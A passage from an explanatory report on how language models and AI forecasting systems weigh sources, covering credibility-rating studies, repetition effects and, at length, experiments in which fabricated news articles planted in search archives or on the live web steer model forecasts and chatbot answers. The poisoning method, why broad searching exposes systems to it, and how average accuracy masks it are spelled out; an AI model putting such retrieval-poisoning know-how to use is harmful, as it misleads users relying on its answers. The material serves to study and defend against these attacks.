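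Kim and colleagues found an improvement of just 0.001, and their 856 contracts came from 70 company calls. They suggest that the method helps most when the market is uncertain. At prices between 50% and 70%, GPT-5.1 and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% in 38 cases, and GPT-5.1 was closer to the outcome in 22 of them, which is not much better than chance. At all other prices, the market was closer in 26 of 32 disagreements. One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi, which runs the contracts, though a result this modest does little to promote the company.

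If the models' forecasts had contained information missing from market prices, prices should later have moved towards those forecasts. Tao and colleagues tested this by simulating a $1 bet whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five points. Selling at the next data collection, normally two days later, lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move away from the forecasts. Three of the four losses were statistically significant.

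When a heavily traded contract matches the user's question, a model should start with the contract's price and adjust only for specific evidence that the price leaves out. The model has more reason to rely on its own reading of the evidence if the contract is thinly traded or covers a slightly different event.

### Moving closer to the consensus

A starting estimate can also make a forecast look better without making it more accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 fairly small open models forecast companies' earnings per share from quarterly reports and the average forecast of professional analysts. In one version the models stated their own forecast, and in the other they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average.

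The adjustments raised the share of the models' forecasts that fell within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%. But the average error against the earnings that companies later reported also rose, and the models beat the best individual analyst less often.

Both versions had the same information, so the difference in their results came from the form of the answer. These models were much weaker than GPT-5.1, and a stronger one might have adjusted the average more sensibly. Still, a developer who judged quality by agreement with the analysts would have chosen the less accurate version.

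## Do models use what they know about sources?

Grouping pages by origin prevents double counting, but a model still has to decide how much weight to give each group. It needs to recognize that a city newspaper is usually a better source than an anonymous blog, and to apply that knowledge when answering a question that isn't about sources. In tests, models recognize better sources moderately well but often fail to apply that knowledge.

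### How models rate news outlets

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked language models to rate news sites. They later updated the study with nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model received only a site's web address and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it didn't know the site. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings with the combined expert score that Lin and colleagues had built from six sets of ratings. That score covered 7,523 of the sites that were still active.

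A rank correlation is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The models' average rank correlation with the experts was 0.50, which is only moderate agreement.

The models agreed much more with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79. A rough calculation shows how much of that agreement has nothing to do with the experts' view. If two models each correlate 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with each other, the correlation left after removing the part they share with the experts is:

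(0.79 − 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72

Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of the outlets from similar training data. A second chatbot's agreement about whether a site is reliable is therefore weak evidence that the first one is right.

Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Larger models more often answered that they didn't know a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models were more likely to guess. In a sample of 200 sites that Yang and Menczer checked by hand, some models rated the wrong organisation. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A browsing model could make the same mistake with a local news site whose name resembles that of a famous one.

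Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 sites and asked them to rate each site "reliable" or "unreliable". NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and the rest unreliable. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also rated 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of them unreliable.

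These errors make a "reliable" rating from GPT-4o mini more informative than an "unreliable" one. The likelihood ratio for a "reliable" rating is at least 0.68 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.5, and could be above 20, while the ratio for an "unreliable" rating is at most 0.97 ÷ 0.32, or about 3. Using this model to block unreliable sites would also block nearly a third of the reliable ones.

The models seem to have relied heavily on reputation, since reading the homepages helped them only a little. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of sites of a given type that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that type (1 is perfect). Without the homepage, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77.

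They also built a system of Gemini agents that chose five of six criteria, downloaded a site's homepage and up to two of its articles, and graded the site on each criterion. In a test on 27 Italian outlets, the system identified all the unreliable ones but had trouble identifying the reliable ones. It usually ranked openness about ownership among its three most important criteria, whereas the 50 members of the public who did the same task rarely chose it.

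A fact-checker would approve of that priority, but the system looked for the answer on the outlet's own pages. On minimumwage.com, it would have found what looked like a respectable institute, with no mention of the public relations firm behind it.

### Political skew in the ratings

Both studies found that models tended to rate right-leaning outlets lower than experts did. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from the model's for 2,683 sites with data on their American audience's politics. In seven of the nine models, this difference was significantly more favourable to left-leaning sites. Loru and colleagues found that models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right.

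Loru and colleagues don't think their result shows a partisan preference. Extreme political language and misinformation often appear together in training data, so a model may treat the language of legitimate conservative journalism as a warning sign. A model that knew little about individual outlets and judged each by its political group would make the same kind of error. Judging by group explains Yang and Menczer's result less well, because using an accurate group average would leave each group's average rating about right.

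The ratings were also easy to change. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. When told to identify as an independent, the models gave ratings closer to the experts' than they did by default. If an assistant adapts to its user's politics, two people with different politics who ask about the runoff could get answers that weigh the same newspaper differently.

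### Answering from a source that deserves no trust

To find out whether models act on their judgements, Ahdritz and Kleiman built the SMeL Test around sources of obviously different quality. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and a rambling, conspiratorial page by an unknown author. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model could learn about them only from the text it was given. The researchers labelled each document with its source and mixed in irrelevant web pages to imitate search results.

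In the first of three tasks, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer to a factual question, and the model was supposed to reply that it didn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one gave slightly different figures, and the model was supposed to use the good source's figure. The third asked for a factual summary, and a model failed if its summary included the fact found only in the bad source. Every prompt included a warning to disregard untrustworthy documents.

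The table gives the error rates when the bad source was the page by an unknown author. When there was also a good source, it was the *New York Times*.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the bad source has an answer | 96% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 47% |
| The two sources disagree | 43% | 17% | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Summary using both sources | 53% | 33% | 31% | 42% | 7% |

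OpenAI's o3 chose the newspaper's figure over the conspiratorial page's about 95% of the time, so it could evidently tell the sources apart. But when only the conspiratorial page had an answer, o3 repeated that page's figure every time. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than others at resolving disagreements between sources, but most of them also tended to repeat the unreliable page's figure when they had no other to compare it with.

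That weakness matters for local questions such as the runoff, where a search may find a claim on only one page. The problem was worse when the weaker source was less obviously bad. When the weaker document came from Reddit, the OpenAI and Google models in the table used its fact in 57% to 87% of their summaries.

In some cases a model identified the bad source and used it anyway. In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its draft then mentioned that the agency might run grants, a detail that appeared only in the fan fiction, and the finished summary gave the grant programme's full name. Ahdritz and Kleiman observed that Gemini often gave a correct warning early in its reasoning and lost track of it later.

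They repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing one from Reuters with one from an unreliable site. They inserted an invented detail into each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, and made the two articles disagree about it. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 29%, from an average of 20%, and Gemini's rose to 24%, from 9%, possibly because the paired articles had similar styles.

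Gemini's result is less bad than it looks because most of its errors were "I don't know" answers, which it gave 22% of the time. When it was asked to explain one of them, its explanation was that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but the documents conflicted. That was enough reason to lean towards Reuters, but Gemini treated the two reports as if they deserved equal weight.

The scoring also marked an answer wrong if it gave both figures, and in the first task it marked any response wrong except declining to answer. A browsing model might serve its user better by writing, "One anonymous page gives a budget of $9.5 billion, but no other source confirms it." The test would count that as the same error as stating the figure as fact. The high error rates therefore show that models rarely decline to answer when told to, but not how often users would be misled.

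### How far a label moves an answer

Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of a source more precisely. They tested 13 open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places, organisations and products. The tables in each pair differed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose between answers A and B.

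Models often have some preference for one answer before they see any source. The researchers therefore recorded the probability of answer A twice, without labels and then with a source attached to each table, and took the difference:

source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 55% without labels. Labels then attribute table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user, and the probability rises to 75%. The model's preference for the agency on this question is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since many models favour whichever option comes first.

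Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. All the models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A newspaper's circulation is at least loosely related to its resources for checking facts, but anyone can buy followers.

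This ranking is a reasonable default for dates of birth and company headquarters. It would work badly for judging whether the government had misled the public, because the agency has a motive to mislead and a newspaper might have checked its claims. Schuster and colleagues similarly argue that no single ranking of sources is right in every context.

### Repetition beats reputation

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media accounts that all gave the same competing answer. They set up the social media side in three ways and measured how much each changed the models' preference compared with one agency against one account.

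| What the model saw against the agency's table | Average change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| The same two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third arrangements, every model switched to the social media answer. The second arrangement contained the same evidence as the first, with two accounts supporting the answer, but the text appeared only once and the models mostly kept their preference for the agency. Showing one account's table twice, which added no new source, had nearly as large an effect as having two accounts.

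Under Goldman's rule, an exact copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change confidence in the claim. These models responded mainly to how often they read a claim. Search results often contain the same agency story or press release on several sites, which is close to the arrangement that misled the models most. Merging the copies and listing the sites above a single text would probably reduce the problem without changing the model.

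Instructions helped less than further training. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no conflicting facts to resolve. Testing 13 models on 15 comparisons gave 195 results. In 139, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, about a fifth, the stated preference clearly favoured one type of source, but the model's earlier answers to questions had clearly favoured the other. A developer who checks only a model's stated preferences could misjudge how it uses sources.

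Forcing a choice between A and B might have created preferences that models wouldn't otherwise show, so Schuster and colleagues also ran a version with the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10% even when neither table had a source and there was no good reason to prefer either answer. Adding sources barely changed how often most models abstained, and 11 models ranked the source types in the same order as in the forced-choice version.

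### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 mostly small models judged real outlets, journals and shops. In one experiment, a model saw two versions of a news story with the same meaning but attributed to different outlets, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Larger models had strong preferences and ranked the outlets similarly. As in Schuster and colleagues' tests, the ranking a model gave when asked directly sometimes differed greatly from the one its choices implied.

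A second experiment used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. For each event, the model had to pick one of the three articles. Khan and colleagues first hid the outlets' names, then showed them, then swapped them between articles. Most of the models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. Swapping the names changed many of the choices, and a right-leaning article was chosen more often when it appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

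Part of this skew came from the outlets' names. A study that looked only at which articles the models chose could have mistaken it for a reaction to conservative arguments. Telling models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

More encouragingly, when models chose between research papers, their preference for a journal depended on the subject. They picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics, but only 19% of the time on computer vision. Historians recommend adjusting a source's weight to the claim in this way. Models did this less with news outlets, which cover many subjects.

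Models found it harder to recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. A model that fails to recognise a genuine account loses some good evidence. Mistaking a fake account for a genuine one is more dangerous. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could invent an account name that models associate with a trusted outlet.

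### Outlet brands in screenshots

Some browsing models look at a page as an image, in which the publisher's name and logo are prominent. In *Brand-as-Memory* (July 2026), Liao and Cao tested seven small open models that read images. They made screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial subjects and changed the newspaper's name at the top. They then asked each model to say, yes or no, whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source".

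With the *New York Times* at the top, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made "yes" about 550 times as probable as "no". With the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, "no" was about 100 times as probable as "yes". The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an American rating service, but with so few outlets the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the rating service's order.

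Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One attributed them to named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. Each version appeared under both respected and disreputable names. They fitted a regression to separate the two influences:

credibility = constant + b₁ × outlet's reputation + b₂ × quality of sourcing

Credibility here is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", and both influences are on a standard scale. The source-override index is the size of b₁ (the effect of the outlet's name) divided by the size of b₂ (the effect of the sourcing quality), so an index above 1 means the name affected the answer more. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index was 2.92 ÷ 1.62, or about 1.8. On average, the model answered "yes" for a poorly sourced article under a respected name and "no" for a well-sourced article under a disreputable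 one.

They repeated the calculation for other features of a page, including the web address on its own.

| Model | Outlet's name | Web address | Page layout | Author's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
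| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models. Page layout outweighed the sourcing in only one model, one of the smallest, which is reassuring because anyone can copy a newspaper's design. Within the InternVL3 family, larger models relied more on the web address.

The question probably inflated the index because it was about the news source, and a badly sourced article in the *New York Times* doesn't make the newspaper disreputable. Liao and Cao found that the outlet's name still had an effect, though of varying size, when they reworded the question. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an article cited specific named sources or records, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet, so the model could assess sourcing when asked about it.

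Liao and Cao also looked for which of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 successive layers the outlet's name acts through. One layer at a time, they copied the internal activity from a run with one newspaper's name into a run with another's. The credibility judgement started to change at layer 19. The quality of the sourcing acted through the same layers, but its signal was much smaller. Adjusting the activity in these layers reduced the advantage of respected names over disreputable ones by 41%.

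Adding a single sentence to the prompt that told the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet worked better, reducing the override by 89%. It is unclear why this succeeded when Khan and colleagues' instruction failed, as the models and tasks were different. It may have helped that Liao and Cao told the model what to use, whereas the other prompt told it only what to avoid. Khan and colleagues also had more success with positive instructions. When they asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller on Amazon in 70% of cases, up from 48%.

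### When the name is good evidence

A model can be right to prefer respected outlets. If a careful newspaper and a gossip site print the same sentence about the runoff, the newspaper's version is stronger evidence. A model that ignored the outlet's name would lose useful information, particularly if the article doesn't explain how the reporter knows.

An outlet's name is misleading when the outlet only repeated the claim, as when a newspaper's site reposts a campaign's press release. Most of the larger models in Liao and Cao's test relied heavily on the web address, which in this case would be the newspaper's. The sourcing in the text shows that the claim came from the campaign, so a model that gives the sourcing too little weight is likely to attribute the claim to the newspaper.

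For the same reason, a prompt that told a browsing model to ignore outlets would go too far. A better prompt would tell it to ask first who made the claim and how they could know, and to use the outlet's reputation to judge the parts its own reporters established.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments includes a model released in late 2026. The strongest models in the SMeL Test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025. Liao and Cao's study is the most recent, but its largest model has only 14 billion parameters. Today's best models may well make fewer of these errors, because they are far more capable and longer reasoning helped in two of the three SMeL tasks.

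But greater ability doesn't guarantee that. GPT-3.5 came out well before the nine models in Yang and Menczer's main comparison, yet it matched their average correlation of 0.50 with the experts. Khan and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences between outlets, which could help or hurt depending on whether those preferences are accurate.

The experiments also gave models little chance to investigate. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, without letting the models reason first. In the SMeL Test, a model had at most two relevant documents and couldn't search for more. A browsing model that doubts a page can look for better coverage. None of these tests measures how often it would. The results are most informative about the last stage, when the model has finished searching and writes an answer from what it found.

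Another limitation is the use of invented facts, which stops a model from answering from memory but also leaves it without background knowledge that could help it notice a false claim. Background knowledge may offer less protection than one would hope. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and its accuracy fell to 34%. The falls were smaller in their main tests of four models, mostly between 11 and 29 points when other AI agents gave misleading replies.

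None of these studies directly compares betting odds, polls, press releases and verified reports, which is the largest gap for a browsing model. They compare publishers, or types of publisher, and a single newspaper's site can contain all four kinds of evidence. A model could rank outlets perfectly and still treat a campaign's private poll as an independent one.

Researchers could easily adapt Schuster and colleagues' measure. They could tell a model that candidate A is ahead, attribute the statement to an independent poll in one version and to a press release from A's campaign in another, and record how far the model's estimate of A's chance of winning moves. With the figures from the runoff example, the estimate should rise from 50% to 75% for the poll but only to 53% for the press release. A third version could put the press release on a newspaper's website, and the estimate should still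 be 53%.

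## What planted articles do to a model's conclusions

Most of the tests so far used invented subjects, whereas a planted article is a fabricated news story about a real person, company or event, which someone publishes so that a search system will pick it up. For example, a week before the runoff, an unknown news site might report that police have charged A with fraud, and no other outlet has the story because it isn't true. Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured how far articles like this move a model's forecast.

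### One false article among 17.4 million

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 settled questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. The answer to about 85% of them was "no". Their news archive held 17.4 million English articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, the forecaster could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it could not look up the outcome.

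The forecasters were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five search queries, rated the retrieved articles for relevance from 1 to 6, and summarised the best ones in bullet points. It then made five forecasts, and the software took the median. Lu and Zhang had a language model write short news articles that supported one answer and added them to their own copy of the archive, so the fake articles never reached the web.

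With one model, planting a single article supporting "yes" for each question moved 56% of the forecasts that had started below 50% to above it. Five articles per question moved 74%, and ten moved 89%.

Some of those forecasts would have crossed the line anyway, since 12% crossed by chance when the researchers ran the same forecaster twice with nothing planted. Five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30% to "yes", apparently because these models treat any coverage of a possibility as a sign that it will happen. The share of eligible forecasts that moved was still 41 to 54 percentage points higher with five planted articles than with five balanced ones. The balanced test always used five articles, so it is less clear how much of the 56% was due to the single planted article.

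One question was whether Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The market probability was 9%, and the forecaster's estimate was 15%. After five planted articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, the forecaster's estimate rose to 95%, but Tether stayed solvent.

The publisher's name made no difference. The average forecast moved by 21 or 22 points whether the planted articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the archive's most frequent outlets. This seems to contradict the tests by Schuster and colleagues, in which similar models preferred some types of source. A likely explanation, though the experiment didn't test it, is that the label didn't reach the forecasting step. That step worked from bullet-point summaries, and the prompts Lu and Zhang printed for rating and summarising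 have no separate place for the publisher's name.

Selecting articles more strictly made the planted ones more harmful. A version of the forecaster that kept only articles rated 5 or 6 for relevance was more accurate than the looser version when there were no planted articles. But planted articles had an average relevance rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because text written to answer the question looks more relevant than ordinary news. When the archive contained five planted articles, the strict version kept an average of 3.7 of them among its 5 articles, while the looser version kept 4.1 among its 10.

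These models were already poor forecasters. With access to the news, the best had a Brier score of 0.184, which is worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by answering 15% to every question. A model that barely weighs evidence is easy to mislead, so we can infer little about stronger models from this result.

### Frontier models follow the article too

Zhang and Stadie tested five much stronger models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote 183 questions about share prices and took another 308, about sport, politics and economic data, from prediction markets and ForecastBench. Each planted article described an invented event but did not include instructions on what the model should conclude.

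In the simplest version, a model read five passages with the planted article at the top. The main measure was how often a forecast that had opposed the article moved to its side. This measure doesn't work for genuine articles, because no attacker has chosen a side for them to support, so the researchers compared planted and genuine articles by how often each changed the model's decision at all.

| Measure | Share prices | Prediction-market questions |
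| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing forecasts that moved to the planted article's side | 82% | 74% |
| The same change when the model had not read the article | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions that changed after a planted article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions that changed after a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

The top row pools several models, whose individual rates ranged from 73% to 97%, so all of them were susceptible. Answers to political questions were among the easiest to change, at 88%, and answers to sports questions were the hardest, at 51%.

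Each genuine article used for comparison was one the system hadn't retrieved from the same fortnight, and most real stories don't matter much to a given question. An attacker can invent whatever news would matter most, so the gap between the effects of planted and genuine articles doesn't show that models trust fabrications more than real news. If regulators had really fined Disney $2.5 billion, as one planted article reported, a good forecaster should have lowered its forecast for the shares.

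The models should not have accepted a report of such a large event from a single unknown site. A fine of that size would be in every financial newspaper within hours, so the lack of other reports was strong evidence against it. The models rarely took this into account. When one model read the five passages, it gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of its forecasts, and only 6% of its explanations included any doubt that the event had happened. The prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to "weigh it critically".

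Models were no more cautious when two planted articles contradicted each other. On these questions, the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% with no planted articles to 31% with two opposing ones. The model's explanation mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash read about an invented supply deal between Texas Instruments and Apple, then an invented lawsuit against Texas Instruments, and forecast a 4% rise in the shares. With the lawsuit first, it forecast a 6.5% fall. Order usually mattered less than it did in this run, and the content of the articles mattered more.

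### Why wide searching finds more fakes

A planted article can affect a forecast only if a search returns it, so Zhang and Stadie also put the articles in an archive and let two leading forecasting systems run their own searches. They rebuilt both systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI that uses Grok, from published descriptions. Stadie also co-wrote the AIA Forecaster paper. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches, and a supervising model reviews their forecasts. The Grok system averages eight independent runs.

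The table shows how often each system found the planted article, followed by how often its opposing forecasts moved to the article's side.

| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share prices | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sport | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic data | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

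The arithmetic of repeated searching accounts for most of the difference. If each search has an independent 17% chance of returning the article, the chance that at least one of ten searches does is:

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ = 84%

Searches are nearly independent when agents approach a question from different angles. One agent looks up a company's earnings, another its rivals and a third the wider economy, and an article that one query misses will probably match another. Searching from different angles also makes these systems good forecasters.

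Reading more also dilutes the article's influence. An agent in the AIA Forecaster read about 22 passages instead of five. When the researchers ensured that the system saw the article, 54% of its opposing forecasts on share prices moved, compared with 80% for a single search using the same three models. When the system used Grok 4.20, the protection disappeared and 96% moved.

In 29% of the runs in which the researchers had forced the article in, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor wrote that one agency report was the only source for the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system lets the supervisor overrule the agents only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searches, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those decisions moved the forecast towards the planted article.

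The exposure figures may be too high for the open web, where a new article competes with far more text than the 2,900 to 4,500 passages in each archive. But a large archive alone doesn't prevent exposure. Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles from an archive of 17.4 million.

### How average accuracy hides the harm

Zhang and Stadie found almost no overall change in how often forecasts on the share-price questions got the direction right, so a developer watching for a drop in accuracy might miss an attack.

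| Planted article's direction | Correct without the article | Correct with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| All 183 questions | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction before the outcome was known and was right about half the time. The forecaster adopted the attacker's guesses, so it was also right about half the time. A user who relied on the forecaster would have unknowingly relied on those guesses.

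In Lu and Zhang's results, planted articles supporting "yes" worsened one forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451. Articles supporting "no" improved it to 0.217, because most of the questions did end in "no", so someone who watched only the score might have mistaken that attack for an improvement to the forecaster.

A better test is to remove one document at a time and see how far the forecast moves. If one article from an unknown site lowers A's forecast chance of winning from 62% to 20%, the developer should look at that article, whoever wins the runoff.

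### Why models can't simply spot the fakes

Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether each was a fabrication. The models classified 98% of the planted articles as fabrications, but also 46% of the genuine news.

The likelihood ratio of a "fabricated" verdict is therefore only 0.98 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.1. If one article in a hundred is a plant, the verdict raises the chance that an article is fake from 1% to about 2%. GLM-5.3 Flash had the best ratio, 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 had the worst, 1.5, because it rejected 68% of the real news.

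The models had no search tool in this test, and the events were too recent to be in their training data, so real surprises and invented ones looked much the same to them. The writing does contain some clues. When told that exactly one of five passages was fake, the models identified it 94% of the time. But in practice, nobody can tell a browsing model how many of its pages are fake.

A "genuine" verdict is more useful, because the judge was about 26 times as likely to give it to a genuine passage as to a planted one. A model could therefore accept the passages judged genuine and search for confirmation of the rest, though this would require extra searches for nearly half of the real news. The test used articles that nobody had adapted to fool the judge, so the ratio would probably be lower against a more careful attacker.

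### What the protections bought and cost

Both pairs of researchers tried protections that a developer could add without retraining the model. The table gives the share of forecasts opposing the planted article that moved to its side.

| Protection | Without it | With it | Cost when nobody is attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 2,000 most frequent publishers (Lu and Zhang, five articles) | 74% | 14% | No loss of accuracy |
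| A separate forecast for each document, then the median (Lu and Zhang, one article) | 56% | 18% | None: the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 |
| A model removes passages that it judges fake (Zhang and Stadie, one article) | 74% | 23% | Lost 34% of genuine passages |
| Eight forecasts from separate parts of the archive, then the median (Zhang and Stadie, one article) | 82% | 14% | Changed 21% of decisions, against 9% for a simple re-run |

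Lu and Zhang also tried a filter that looks for the statistical signs of machine-written text. It removed every planted article in the basic test and 5% of the genuine ones.

The approved list can exclude useful reporting, depending on the question. Large publishers cover most subjects that attract international forecasters, but the best reporter on a mayoral runoff may work for a small local site that no such list includes. The list also helps only if the system can confirm who published an article, and Lu and Zhang recommend signed feeds and verified web domains to do this.

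Making a separate forecast from each article is attractive because it also improved ordinary accuracy. The small models had been treating several articles together as stronger evidence than they were, and reading them one at a time reduced that error. Stronger models may have less of this error to correct, and each additional forecast takes more computing.

The fake-news filter has the most worrying drawback, since it removed 47% of the fresh, genuine articles added to test it. A forecaster that discards nearly half of today's news will be slow to respond to a real court ruling. The filter also made forecasts more cautious, and even with nothing planted, only 37% of confident forecasts stayed confident and on the same side.

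Combining the filter with separate parts of the archive lowered the figure to 11%, close to the 9% that chance produced. The combination needed 48 model calls for each forecast instead of one and discarded 39% of genuine passages. It also requires control of the archive, and a system that searches the open web can't divide the web into parts.

Each of these protections lost some or all of its effect against a simulated attacker who had prepared for it, and even the combination weakened. They still make an attack harder, which helps somewhat when little money or power is at stake.

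### Invented pages and public chatbots

Both experiments used private archives. Other researchers have put invented pages on the live web and asked public chatbots about them.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic of these tests. A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material, such as a newly coined term or an event in its first hours. The researchers prepared 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subject.

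The page appeared in 31% of responses, usually as a cited source, but this includes responses that only listed the link. About 30% of responses cited the page or used its content, and 27% of that content came with a warning. Roughly 22% of all responses therefore passed on something from the page with no warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

The page's visibility to search engines mattered more. The success rate was 42% on sites with medium or high visibility, compared with 31% overall. This gap suggests that pages almost never appeared if they were on new sites that search engines had to discover for themselves. As in Zhang and Stadie's archives, the main obstacle was getting the page found.

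The smaller tests had similar results. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that four tools cited an invented concept within a week, though the researchers had little success with most of the other topics they tried. NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity presented "bixonimania" as a real illness based on fake papers. Human researchers also cited those papers in a peer-reviewed journal. Google said that Gemini's answers came from an earlier model.

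*The AI Slop Loop* describes how the blogger lilyraynyc published a page about a Google search update that never happened. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented the update as fact. They also linked an invented detail about pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024, which made the story more convincing than it was on the original page.

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a luxury paperweight company and spread conflicting stories about it. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, nearly all of the eight AI platforms used the false stories even though the company's official page denied them. Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins. The evidence for that is weak, because the official page was as fictional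 as the other stories and the models had no true account to find. Ahrefs, which ran the test, sells search-marketing software and benefits if companies worry about what chatbots say.

### The dispute over the Pravda sites

Governments have a motive to do the same thing on a larger scale. Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that the network was writing for chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

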